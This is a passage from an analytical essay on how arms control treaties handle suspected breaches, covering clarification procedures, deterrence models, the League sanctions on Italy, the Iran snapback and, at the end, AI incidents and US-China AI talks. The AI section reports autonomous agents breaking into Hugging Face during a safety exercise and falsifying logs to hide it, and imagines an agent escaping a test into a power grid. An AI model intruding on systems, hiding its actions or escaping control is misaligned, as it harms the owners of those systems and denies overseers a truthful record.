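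Under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Council decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, so a finding needs 28 votes. The Council can ask B to correct the situation by a set date. If B does not, *Article XII* lets the Conference suspend B's rights and privileges under the convention on the Council's recommendation. The Conference can also recommend collective measures to the parties if a banned activity could seriously damage the convention's purpose. If it cannot reach consensus on these decisions, it makes them by two thirds of the members present and voting.

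All these sanctions are optional. The Conference must take cases of particular gravity to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, but it decides which cases qualify. UNIDIR's *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) praises the convention's clear division of responsibilities, in which the technical staff gather and report facts and governments decide what to do about them.

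### Nuclear tests: an answer within 48 hours

The test ban's negotiators used the chemical convention as a model but allowed much less time. A party must answer another party's clarification request within 48 hours. If the request goes through the treaty's Executive Council, which would have 51 members, the Council has 24 hours to forward it, the party has 48 hours to answer and the Council has another 24 hours to pass the answer back, so the requesting state should have the answer within 96 hours. A state that remains dissatisfied after a second round of clarification can call a meeting of the Council.

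The negotiators disagreed about whether a state should have to consult before requesting an inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan were among those that wanted this requirement. Others feared that it would delay inspections, because some traces that inspectors look for soon disappear. Under the compromise, states "should, whenever possible" try to clarify the matter first, and any request for an inspection must either report the result or explain why the state did not try.

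After such a request, consultation and preparation for the inspection happen at the same time. The Director-General asks the accused state for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The Council must decide within 96 hours of the request, and if it approves, the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

Under the test ban, at least 30 Council members must vote for an inspection, so 22 can prevent it by voting against or abstaining. Under the chemical convention, an inspection proceeds if at least 11 members refuse to stop it. Chalmers and Wingo cite the US National Academy of Sciences' concern that the test ban's Council might demand so much evidence that it never approved an inspection.

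The parties would at least start with common evidence. A worldwide sensor network, most of it already in place, monitors for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and for radioactive particles and gases. The Academy estimated that to be 90 percent confident of evading the network's seismic sensors, a state would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive. The technical staff distribute the data to every party but do not judge whether anyone has broken the treaty.

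| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty (not in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Any party can request a meeting | Any party, directly or through the Executive Council | Any party, directly or through the Executive Council |
| Deadline | 60 days to hold the meeting; none for an answer | 10 days to answer | 48 hours to answer; 72 if there is an inspection request |
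| Who investigates | Nobody at the meeting stage, though experts may advise; the Security Council after a complaint | A group of experts, or inspectors | Inspectors, if 30 of 51 Council members approve |
| Who makes a finding | The parties at the meeting, by consensus if possible; otherwise each party for itself | The Executive Council, by 28 of 41 votes | The Executive Council, by 34 of 51 votes |
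| What may follow | A complaint to the Security Council | A request to correct the situation, suspension of rights, collective measures, referral to the UN | The same |

The test ban treaty's clarification procedure remains largely untested, and its details have largely not been worked out in writing. A working group preparing for the treaty began drafting guidelines and model letters for clarification requests in 2002, but shelved them a year later. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. India, Israel and Pakistan are among those that have not, so their views on consultation still matter.

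### Cuba's charge of 1997

In December 1996 Cuba detected an outbreak of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops. A few months earlier a Cuban airline pilot had reported seeing an American aircraft release a substance while crossing the island. According to Zanders (2022), in *Treaties are like Roses*, Cuba linked the pest to this authorised flight and formally accused the United States of biological warfare in a note to the UN Secretary-General in April 1997.

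In June Cuba asked Russia to call a meeting under Article V. Russia, Britain and the United States are the convention's depositaries, the governments that handle its formal paperwork. Zanders and Hart's *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* describes Cuba's request as the first use of such a procedure since the convention entered into force in 1975.

Ian Soutar, a British ambassador, chaired the meeting in Geneva from 25 to 27 August, which 81 parties attended. Cuba argued that the insect had never appeared in Cuba before December 1996, and that the size of the population suggested it had arrived at about the time of the flight. It also said the aircraft had spraying equipment for destroying crops. The United States produced the flight manifest and the aircraft's specifications to show that its tanks had been full of fuel. It said the pilot had released smoke to warn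 the Cuban aircraft of his presence. It added that strong winds could have blown the insects over from the Bahamas, or travellers or traders could have brought them in.

The parties disagreed about whether the consultative meeting was enough. According to the BWC States Parties' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997), some thought the meeting had been too short to resolve everything, while others thought that simply holding it had fulfilled the duty to consult and cooperate. The second group had a good point about consultation, but Article V also requires cooperation in solving the problem, and the parties did little of that in three days of statements.

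The parties therefore gave themselves until 27 September to send written comments, including their own experts' views. Soutar and six vice-chairmen were to consult on these and report by the end of the year. Only a few of the submissions analysed the evidence in technical detail. North Korea alone concluded that the United States had broken the convention, while the others found the evidence insufficient or reached no conclusion.

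Soutar's group also reached no definitive conclusion, citing the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time. By the August meeting, the outbreak was eight months old, and no independent experts had gone to Cuba under the convention to study it. The 60-day deadline could not prevent this delay because it started only when Cuba made its request. Cuba did not take the matter further.

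### Russia's charges over laboratories in Ukraine

Russia requested the second formal meeting in June 2022, four months after invading Ukraine. It had first put its questions directly to Ukraine and the United States. The United States replied that parts of the supporting documents were too blurred to read and invited Russia to send better copies, but Russia asked for a formal meeting instead. Britain, the only depositary not involved in the dispute, convened it in August and September, and 89 parties took part.

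The charges concerned an American programme, funded by the Department of Defense, that supported biological laboratories in Ukraine. Russia made several arguments:

- The military funding, and the study of diseases that Russia did not consider a priority for Ukrainian public health, suggested that the work was not peaceful.
- An institute in Ukraine held more strains of cholera and anthrax than protective research required.
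- Ukrainian research on how bats and migratory birds carry disease had a military purpose.
- An American patent from 2015, for a drone that could release mosquitoes, indicated that the United States was breaking the convention.

Russia submitted 23 working papers, 13 of which were versions of its original questions, and attached 184 pages of scanned documents. Ukraine and the United States did not answer every question, but they addressed every area of concern. Scientists and lawyers explained what the projects did and argued that Russia had misread some of the agreements. Both governments also pointed to Russian research and patents very similar to those in Russia's complaint.

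After 42 other parties had spoken, the meeting ended without consensus, although the parties agreed that they had followed the 1991 procedure. Russia, China, Belarus, Cuba, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe then declared that the questions remained unresolved and called for a complaint to the Security Council. The United States claimed that this statement had circulated before the meeting began, which would mean that its signatories had judged the answers inadequate before hearing them.

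Russia proposed that the Security Council investigate its accusations, and the Council voted on 2 November 2022. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if no member had a veto. Russia kept repeating its accusations at BWC meetings. In December 2023 the United States declared the consultation "completed and closed".

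### The value of an inconclusive meeting

Chalmers and Wingo argue that these meetings focus and contain a dispute and give its outcome some legitimacy. Cuba would have struggled to justify a complaint to the Security Council after only one government had accepted its case. Russia did complain to the Council, but it had no finding to cite and persuaded none of the elected members. Each accused government could also present its evidence to more than 80 others, which gave them better information than press reports and speeches.

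But neither meeting cleared the accused. A government that wants to spread doubt may be satisfied with a report that there was no consensus. It can submit as much material and ask as many questions as it likes, and small delegations may be unable to check hundreds of pages in a few days. None of the three treaties sets a penalty specifically for frivolous clarification requests. Under the test ban, the Council can charge a state for an abusive inspection request or suspend its right to make more of them, but these penalties do not apply to clarification requests.

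The defence depends partly on how credible the accusations are. Few governments found Cuba's charge or Russia's convincing, so letting them lapse after a meeting did little harm. An inconclusive meeting could have done much more harm in the case of the Soviet Union, which did have a secret biological weapons programme. The United States raised the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and in 1991 it joined Britain in accusing Moscow openly, but neither government called a formal meeting. If they had, the Soviet Union could have denied everything and prevented a consensus.

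The United States and Britain instead agreed with Russia in 1992 to visit each other's sites. The visits produced evidence of past Soviet violations, but the arrangement had collapsed by 1995 because of unanswered questions and Russian counter-accusations. Access to the buildings established more than either formal meeting had, but it did not settle the dispute.

### Quiet requests under the chemical convention

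Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, requests made outside the formal procedure produced the best results. In 2003 Britain told the other parties that it had asked several states about gaps and oddities in their declarations of chemical activities. It had usually received a written answer and then held private talks. Some states had corrected their declarations, and some had invited British officials to visit a site. In other cases Britain could not be completely assured because information about past activities no longer existed.

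Britain deliberately kept these exchanges informal and confidential. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Council must inform all the parties of any request made through it, so a state cannot admit an error there privately. Correcting a form is much easier when done quietly, particularly if the mistake was innocent. However, these successes are by Britain's own account, and outsiders cannot tell how many similar talks failed.

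In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in England, and his daughter with the nerve agent Novichok. Britain also chose not to use the formal procedure, and instead asked Russia through diplomatic channels to declare its Novichok programme and explain how the poison had reached England. Russia denied having such a programme and complained that Britain should have invoked Article IX. The Council made no finding. Britain and other governments expelled Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions of their own.

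### The questions about Alexei Navalny

Navalny, a Russian opposition leader, fell ill in August 2020 and received treatment in Germany. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, confirmed that someone had poisoned him with a nerve agent of the Novichok group. In 2021, 45 parties invoked Article IX and asked Russia four things:

- what it had done about the incident in light of its duties under the convention;
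- what its enquiries had concluded, and how it explained the OPCW's results;
- what further steps it planned;
- what had become of a planned visit by OPCW experts.

The governments did not ask in any of their four questions whether the Russian state had poisoned Navalny. This gave Russia a chance to treat the attack as a crime that somebody else had committed on its territory. But several of them had already said they held Russia responsible, and any serious answer would have meant accepting that there had been a Novichok attack to investigate.

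Russia called the suspicions far-fetched and questioned whether Navalny had been poisoned with Novichok. It published confidential correspondence with the OPCW and several European governments, and asked them about Navalny's medical treatment and the OPCW's work in Germany. Germany, France, Sweden and Britain replied, and the two sides kept exchanging statements and requests. By May 2024, when Chalmers and Wingo published their account, Navalny had died in a Russian prison and neither side had satisfied the other.

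### Riot control agents in Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use riot control agents such as tear gas but forbids using them as a method of warfare. Reports on Russian television suggested that Russian troops had used them this way in Ukraine, and Ukraine passed similar reports to the OPCW. In October 2023 Germany and six other parties asked Russia whether it had used riot control agents in combat.

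Russia answered the direct question with a one-word denial. It then accused Ukraine of using them and asked Germany what it knew about the incidents that Ukraine had reported. Russia's answer was direct, but it was no more useful than the long argument over Navalny.

This time both sides took their requests to the Executive Council, which made a group of experts and a special session possible. By May 2024 neither Russia nor Germany had called a special session. Russia was about to lose its seat on the Council after a vote the previous November, but it would keep the right to attend a special session about its own request.

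### Why some procedures establish more than others

A deadline for answering questions does not by itself resolve a dispute. Russia answered questions about Navalny's poisoning and about riot control agents, but the disputes continued. Short deadlines are most useful when evidence disappears quickly, as radioactive gases do after a nuclear test. They also make clear when a government refuses to answer, but they cannot ensure that an answer is satisfactory.

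Independent technical evidence makes more difference, partly by persuading other governments. Chalmers and Wingo suggest that the OPCW's analysis may explain why 45 parties joined the clarification request over Navalny's poisoning but only seven joined the one over riot control agents, on which the OPCW had drawn no conclusion. There may also have been political reasons. The analysis identified the poison but not who used it, and Russia did not say it was persuaded.

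The OPCW was able to go further with Syria. As Chalmers and Wingo recount, it found good reason to think that Syria had used chemical weapons in 2017. Its Council told Syria to declare its remaining weapons and production facilities properly. When Syria did not, the Conference suspended several of Syria's rights in 2021. Neither body needed consensus, so Syria could not block the suspension by voting against it.

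The same voting rules applied in the Navalny case, yet by May 2024 the Council and Conference had made no finding. A majority rule is of limited use if governments do not want a vote or are unsure of winning it. It would probably have helped if the OPCW could have identified who was responsible, as it had in Syria's case, because governments would then have had a specific conclusion to vote on. The BWC meetings had no independent investigation and little prospect of a decision. Their rules allowed voting as a last resort, but many governments would have had little basis for a vote after hearing only the parties' competing accounts.

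The test ban would have the best shared evidence of the three treaties if the explosion was large enough to detect. That evidence would be less useful in disputes over what the ban covers. The United States believes that Russia has carried out very small nuclear experiments that do not comply with the American reading of the treaty, and sensors designed to detect larger explosions may not settle the dispute. The clarification procedure also helps little if a bomb explodes in international waters and nobody knows which state to ask.

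Syria's suspension was based on a finding, but Syria did not correct its declarations as the Council had demanded. Some of Britain's private enquiries led to corrected declarations, although none produced a finding. The states concerned could easily fix an omission, whereas Russia would have had to admit to poisoning a political opponent or using a banned method of warfare. Even a very good consultation procedure would have struggled to get that admission.

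## Whether consultation without sanctions deters violations

By the time governments consult, the suspected breach has usually happened. A duty to consult would be worth much more if the prospect of having to explain themselves deterred governments from cheating. Scholars disagree about whether it does, mainly because they disagree about why states break treaties. Dunworth points out that drafters who think states comply only when it directly serves them will want sanctions and strong enforcement powers, while those who think governments take a longer view of their interests will prefer to encourage and help states to comply.

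### Breaches that nobody planned

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) makes the best-known case for dealing with breaches through discussion. Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties. They argue that officials save time by following an agreed rule instead of repeatedly weighing its advantages and disadvantages, that governments rarely sign treaties that conflict with their interests, and that officials feel bound by the law.

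On this view, few breaches are deliberate, and three other causes are more common:

- Ambiguity. The text does not settle whether the conduct is allowed, and each side can defend its reading in good faith.
- Incapacity. The government wants to comply but cannot. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricts. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to collect the figures.
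- Time. Changing an industry or dismantling an arsenal takes years, so a state can look non-compliant when it is only partway through.

Chayes and Chayes treat these causes as legal defences. If the other states accept an accused state's defence, there was strictly no violation. Consultation gives the accused state a place to present its defence. Punishing a state that lacks statisticians does little to help it comply, and Chayes and Chayes also consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

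The weak point is the claim that deliberate breaches are rare. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can verify the general level of compliance, and ask how a statistician would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They rely on general familiarity with foreign affairs and on a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only 40 theoretically interesting cases in two centuries of American history in which the government seriously considered breaking an inconvenient commitment. Even if the claim is true, it is less reassuring for arms control than for ozone reporting, because one deliberate arms control breach can do more damage than many late ozone reports.

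Governments can also exploit ambiguity. Before the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet Union had built other radars up to 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably still on the "periphery" where the ABM Treaty allowed them. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviets to build the Krasnoyarsk radar 700 kilometres inland. That is speculation, but if they were right, a complaint about the earlier radars might have deterred the clearer breach at Krasnoyarsk.

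Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty does not need perfect compliance. They compare treaties to speed limits on American highways, where drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police leave them alone. The comparison also suggests how tolerance could weaken deterrence. Drivers know roughly how far over the limit they can go, and a government could learn how large a breach its treaty partners will tolerate from how they react to small ones.

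### Treaties that ask little

Few scholars deny that most states keep most of their treaties. According to Simmons, even leading realists, who explain foreign policy by power and interest, would admit that compliance is fairly widespread. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept this but dispute the conclusion that enforcement matters little.

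"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" describes a school board member who wants to cut music funding. She counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, finds no difference, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less are playing easier pieces. States similarly choose which treaties to sign, and they will avoid demanding ones if they cannot enforce them.

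Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating while others comply. In their example, two countries would each set tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. If a treaty cuts tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. With permanent retaliation, the deepest cut they can sustain is about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper treaties will require stronger punishment in any model where the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation.

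The SALT commission in Geneva may have worked well partly because neither side had much to gain by breaking the agreements' terms. The United States was not building any land-based missile launchers when it agreed to the 1972 freeze on them, and SALT II would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent.

The INF Treaty and START are harder to explain, since they required large cuts and had no penalty clauses. Downs and colleagues suggest that these treaties look deeper than they were because the Soviet political system was about to disappear. That explanation fits START, signed in 1991, better than the INF Treaty, signed in 1987, when few people expected the Soviet Union to collapse. Both governments destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty on schedule, and the dispute over Russia's new cruise missile came much later. The INF Treaty therefore seems to be a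 case of deep cooperation without agreed sanctions, although each side knew that the other could leave and build missiles again.

Downs and colleagues take their examples of deliberate cheating from the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. An unclear clause does not explain an excess that large. Two of the paper's other examples are weaker. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were about 3,000 tons over the limit of 33,000, but the United States relied on a clause that allowed that much extra weight for protection against air and submarine attack. Japan began building the battleship *Yamato* only after the treaty had expired.

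The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Downs and colleagues want a credible prospect of punishment, but do not insist that the treaty itself provide it. They suspect that the most effective enforcement is decentralised, with individual states retaliating or linking progress on one issue to progress on another. A treaty that only requires consultation could satisfy them if its parties were likely to respond to a breach in these ways after consulting.

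### What a cheat expects to happen

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, had focused on that likelihood more than 30 years earlier. Iklé (1960), *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes at length. Iklé wrote that a violator will not be deterred if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

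Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". He distinguished two kinds of military response. Restorative measures return the injured state to the position it would have been in without the treaty. Punitive measures, such as a general military build-up, leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. He thought restorative measures deterred poorly, because a violator gains if undetected and loses nothing if caught.

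A simple illustrative model with invented numbers makes his argument easier to test. Suppose a state gains G by violating a treaty. The other parties detect the violation with probability p and, if they detect it, respond with probability r. Their response inflicts a loss of C on the violator. The expected loss from cheating is p × r × C, and the treaty deters the state if this exceeds G.

Suppose the gain from a violation (G) is 10, the cost to the violator if the other parties respond (C) is 40, and the chance of detection (p) is 0.5. The expected cost is then 20 × r, where r is the chance, as the potential violator sees it, that the others act on what they find. This exceeds the gain only if r is above 0.5, so to be deterred, the potential violator has to think that the others are more likely than not to act.

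| After detection | r | Expected cost | Above the gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each government waits for the others | 0.4 | 8 | No |
| Consultation produces facts that most governments accept | 0.6 | 12 | Yes |
| Consultation drags on until governments lose interest | 0.3 | 6 | No |
| The penalty is certain | 1 | 20 | Yes |

The model also supports Iklé's doubts about restorative measures. If the response only takes back the gain, C equals the gain of 10, and p × r × 10 cannot exceed 10 however determined the other parties are. This is a problem for states that rely on countermeasures, which the law requires to be proportionate and not punitive. In the earlier missile launcher example, A builds 20 to match B's extra 20, and B loses little except the money it spent on its own 20. To be deterred, B would have to fear a greater loss, such as the end of the treaty or the loss of other agreements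 it wants.

Even a penalty that is certain to follow detection cannot compensate for poor detection. If p falls to 0.2, the expected cost is only 8 even when r is 1. But a modest penalty can deter violations if detection and response are both likely. Downs and colleagues describe how, for more than 20 years, oil tanker operators ignored international limits on dumping oil at sea. From 1978, new rules required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. The new tanks were much easier to check than discharges at sea, so the case does not show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

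The model leaves out two things that Chayes and Chayes would consider important. Discovering a violation may itself reduce the violator's gain, for example if the other parties can then prepare for a secret weapon. The calculation also does not apply to a government that broke the treaty by mistake or could not comply.

### How consultation changes the chance of a response

The accuser often does not know at first whether the breach was deliberate or a mistake. Consultation can help it find out, because a government that made an honest mistake usually has little reason not to correct it. If the accused refuses an easy correction, the other parties have more reason to think the breach was deliberate, and r should rise.

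Agreement on the facts makes punishment more likely. Iklé thought the evidence had to strike the public as authoritative and impartial. Roberts adds that by 2001 many American allies no longer trusted the United States to provide such evidence, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using toxins in Asia. He notes that some governments may also find it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in a punishment. That excuse is harder to use after a consultation in which the accused has responded to the evidence.

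Consultation can also spread the blame for responding to a violation. A government that imposes sanctions alone risks its trade and other dealings with the violator, whereas governments that have questioned the violator together can share that risk. Many scholars assume that institutions support retaliation and reputation by supplying information on who complies, but Dai observes that these scholars have made little effort to specify how institutions do this.

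Consultation can also lower r in several ways. The most obvious is delay, which gives the violator time to finish the violation and other governments time to lose interest. A violator can also offer part of what the others want. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, found that Germany in the 1920s, Iraq in the 1990s and North Korea all made such partial concessions when caught.

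Governments may also hesitate for their own reasons. Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group sceptical of arms control, gave two at a symposium published as Trachtenberg (2026), *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology*. A government that has invested in a treaty may not want to admit that the other side is breaking it, and it may fear that pressure will destroy what remains of the agreement. She counts the belief that consultations correct violations among several unsound assumptions behind arms control. Roberts identifies a further difficulty with many parties, which is that a breach may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

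The most pessimistic evidence comes from Koch and colleagues, who studied German violations of the Versailles treaty, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991 and North Korea's nuclear programme. The other parties deterred none of these violations and resolved only the radar dispute peacefully. In most cases, the violator cared much more about breaking the limits than the other parties did about enforcing them.

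But all four cases are violations, so deterrence failed in each. The study acknowledges that critics may call the sample skewed and replies that arms agreements nobody ever violated are rare. This does not answer the objection, because a state can break one clause of an agreement and still be deterred from breaking others. The cases are more useful as evidence of how violators think. The Soviet Union expected the United States to see the radar and assumed it could tolerate the response. In terms of the model, p was close to 1, and Moscow judged that r × C was too low to matter.

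### Article 16 and the sanctions on Italy

If deterrence depends on r, the probability that a violation is punished, a drafter might try to fix r at 1 by making the penalty automatic. Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant came close to this. A member that went to war in disregard of the Covenant's rules on settling disputes was deemed, by that fact alone, to have committed an act of war against all the other members. The other members undertook to cut off all trade and financial relations with it immediately. The Council had to recommend any military action, but the economic sanctions did not depend on its vote.

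Article 16 did not specify who decided whether a member had broken the rules. In October 1921 the League Assembly adopted resolutions to guide members until they could amend the article. Each member had to decide for itself whether a breach had occurred, and one that found a breach still had to act. The Council could give an opinion, recommend a date for starting economic pressure, and let particular states delay their part. There was now no single r for the whole League, because each of some 50 governments would make its own judgement, knowing that an honest one might mean losing a trading partner.

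The League did not apply the article to Japan, because it never formally found that Japan had resorted to war in breach of the Covenant. Governments that did not want to impose sanctions had good reason to avoid that finding.

Italian troops clashed with Ethiopian forces at Walwal in December 1934, and Ethiopia took the dispute to the League of Nations in January 1935. For months the League's Council left the two sides to arbitrate while Italy shipped an army to its colonies in East Africa. In September the arbitrators blamed neither side for the clash. Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October.

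The League then moved quickly. On 7 October the Council's members other than Italy agreed that Italy had gone to war in disregard of the Covenant, and within days 50 members of the Assembly had taken the same position. Austria, Hungary and Albania had not. A committee worked out common measures:

- an embargo on selling arms to Italy;
- a ban on loans;
- a ban on imports from Italy;
- a ban on selling it certain materials, including rubber and tin.

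The League's trade measures began on 18 November, 46 days after Italy invaded Ethiopia. They did not cover oil, coal or steel, although Article 16 required members to sever all trade. Members discussed adding oil, but Italy might have bought more of it from the United States, which was outside the League. Britain and France did not want a war with a country they hoped would be an ally against Germany, and they left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. In December newspapers revealed that the British and French foreign ministers had drawn up a plan to give Italy a large part of Ethiopia.

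Italian forces entered the Ethiopian capital, Addis Ababa, on 5 May 1936, and League members ended the sanctions in July.

An invasion is obvious, so p was 1. Once the war began, r was also high, since most members did impose something. The main failure was in C, because governments that felt obliged to respond chose measures that both they and Italy could withstand. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week. The remark is weak evidence, since he was speaking to an ally two years after winning, but losing oil would clearly have hurt a motorised army more than losing tin.

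Deterrence also depended on what Italy expected before it invaded Ethiopia. Italy had seen the League confer for well over a year about Manchuria without imposing sanctions, and it had used the months of arbitration in 1935 to prepare. It had little reason to expect the League to apply Article 16 as written.

### The snapback against Iran

The authors of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to avoid this weakness by specifying the penalty in advance. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other parties lifted sanctions. If Iran broke the deal, earlier United Nations sanctions would return without any new decision to impose them. The deal and Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed it, set out the following stages:

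1. A party takes its complaint to the Joint Commission, in which all the parties sit. The commission has 15 days, unless the parties agree on more.
2. Foreign ministers can then take up to 15 days. A three-member advisory board can give a non-binding opinion, either alongside the ministers or instead of them.
3. If the dispute remains unresolved, the commission has up to five more days to consider the board's opinion.
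4. A party that is still dissatisfied, and believes there is "significant non-performance", can notify the Security Council.
5. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it does not, they return.

The whole process could therefore take about 65 days. The last step reversed the usual effect of the veto, much as the Geneva Protocol had reversed the effect of a dissenting vote. Russia could not use its veto to block sanctions on Iran, because the vote was on keeping them lifted, and the United States, Britain or France could veto that.

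But nothing happened until a party chose to notify the Council. The model's r therefore depended on a political decision, as it had under Article 16, and the Europeans took a long time to make it. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. Britain, France and Germany started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and then extended it. They still had not gone to the Council when Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021, far above the limit of 3.67 percent.

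In August 2020, the United States tried to use the snapback clause for the Iran nuclear deal, which was meant to restore UN sanctions automatically. Most Security Council members, including Britain and France, replied that the United States was not entitled to use it because it was no longer a participant in the deal, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

The three European governments finally acted because their power to restore sanctions was about to expire, on 18 October 2025. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and inspectors had lost most of their access. The Europeans offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. They notified the Council on 28 August. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed without a veto, with four votes in favour, nine against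 and two abstentions. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York time.

Iran, Russia and China called the step invalid. They argued that the Europeans had not completed the consultation stages and could not invoke a deal they had broken themselves, notably by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in October 2023. The Europeans replied that they had begun the procedure in 2020, had tried for years to settle the matter, and had kept their sanctions because Iran was already in breach.

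The text of the resolution favours the Europeans. It requires a notification from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance, and only encourages the parties to use the deal's dispute procedure first. The nuclear deal itself is less helpful to them, since it calls for the complaining party to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure. Iran's argument about European breaches also has some basis in the general principle that a state should not benefit from its own wrongdoing. No court has ruled on these arguments. Russia and China said they would not treat the sanctions as binding, which reduced C even though the clause had operated as written.

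The snapback's deterrent effect is hard to isolate. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits until the United States left the deal, but Iran was also receiving the deal's benefits in those years. After 2018, Iran already faced severe American sanctions, so restored UN sanctions would have added less. Iranian officials also tried to discourage the response, much as Iklé had predicted, by warning that Iran might leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if UN sanctions returned. The warning may have contributed to the European delay.

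The 30-day deadline did produce one concession. On 9 September Iran agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency on a procedure for resuming inspections, but said the agreement would lapse if the sanctions returned. The Europeans judged this insufficient and let the deadline pass. They could then no longer offer to withhold the UN sanctions, and lifting them again would require a new Security Council resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

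The consultation stages delayed the penalty for more than five years and then gave Iran a reason to dispute it. The parties could have avoided part of that dispute by recording when consultation ended. The deal let them extend the initial 15-day period by agreement, and they did so in 2020 without setting a new deadline.

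## Incidents and breaches in existing arrangements on AI

Most of the disputes described so far began when one state suspected another of breaking a written limit. AI can also do serious harm without anyone breaking an agreement, for example when a company loses control of a system it is testing. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such incidents, but they have agreed on very little that either could accuse the other of breaking.

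### Four kinds of event

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. An event can be an incident, a breach of an agreement, or both, and sometimes nobody can tell which at first.

- Incident without breach. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They then tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. No state had promised another that it would prevent such a thing.
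- Breach without incident. Suppose two states promise to tell each other before any of their companies trains a model above a certain size. One of them says nothing, and the model turns out to be harmless.
- Both. Suppose the two states also promise to keep AI agents out of each other's hospital networks, and an agent run by one government shuts down a hospital in the other country.
- Status unknown. Chinese engineers find an AI agent inside the control system of a power grid and trace it to servers in the United States. It could be an American military operation, a company's agent that has escaped from a test, or a criminal's tool running on rented machines.

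The last kind is probably the most dangerous, because the victim may have to decide how to react before it knows what happened. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not attacked deliberately if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy also warns that rivals could easily mistake such an incident for intentional escalation.

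A channel for warnings helps in some versions of the power grid case. If an American company realises that its agent has escaped and tells the US government, Washington can warn Beijing, and the Chinese engineers will know that they are dealing with an escaped agent. A duty to warn requires nothing more of Washington.

But Washington might send no warning, because it does not know about the agent or because the agent is its own. China would then need an answer from the United States. A duty to warn covers what a government knows about its own side's systems, but does not oblige it to reply when the other side suspects it of something, let alone to supply evidence. China could ask over the same telephone line, and the United States could reply that it has nothing to report.

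### From Geneva to Washington

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that the talks went badly. The American delegation wanted to discuss AI systems that escape human control, but the Chinese delegation treated this as an academic concern and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally regards any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

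The officials quoted by name are all American, and a Chinese participant might describe the meeting differently. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the United States wanted to manage specific risks. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation.

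In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrow understanding in Peru. The *Los Angeles Times* describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The White House's summary at the time affirmed only that humans should control the decision to use such weapons. Either side could use AI to interpret radar data or draw up a list of targets without contradicting that statement.

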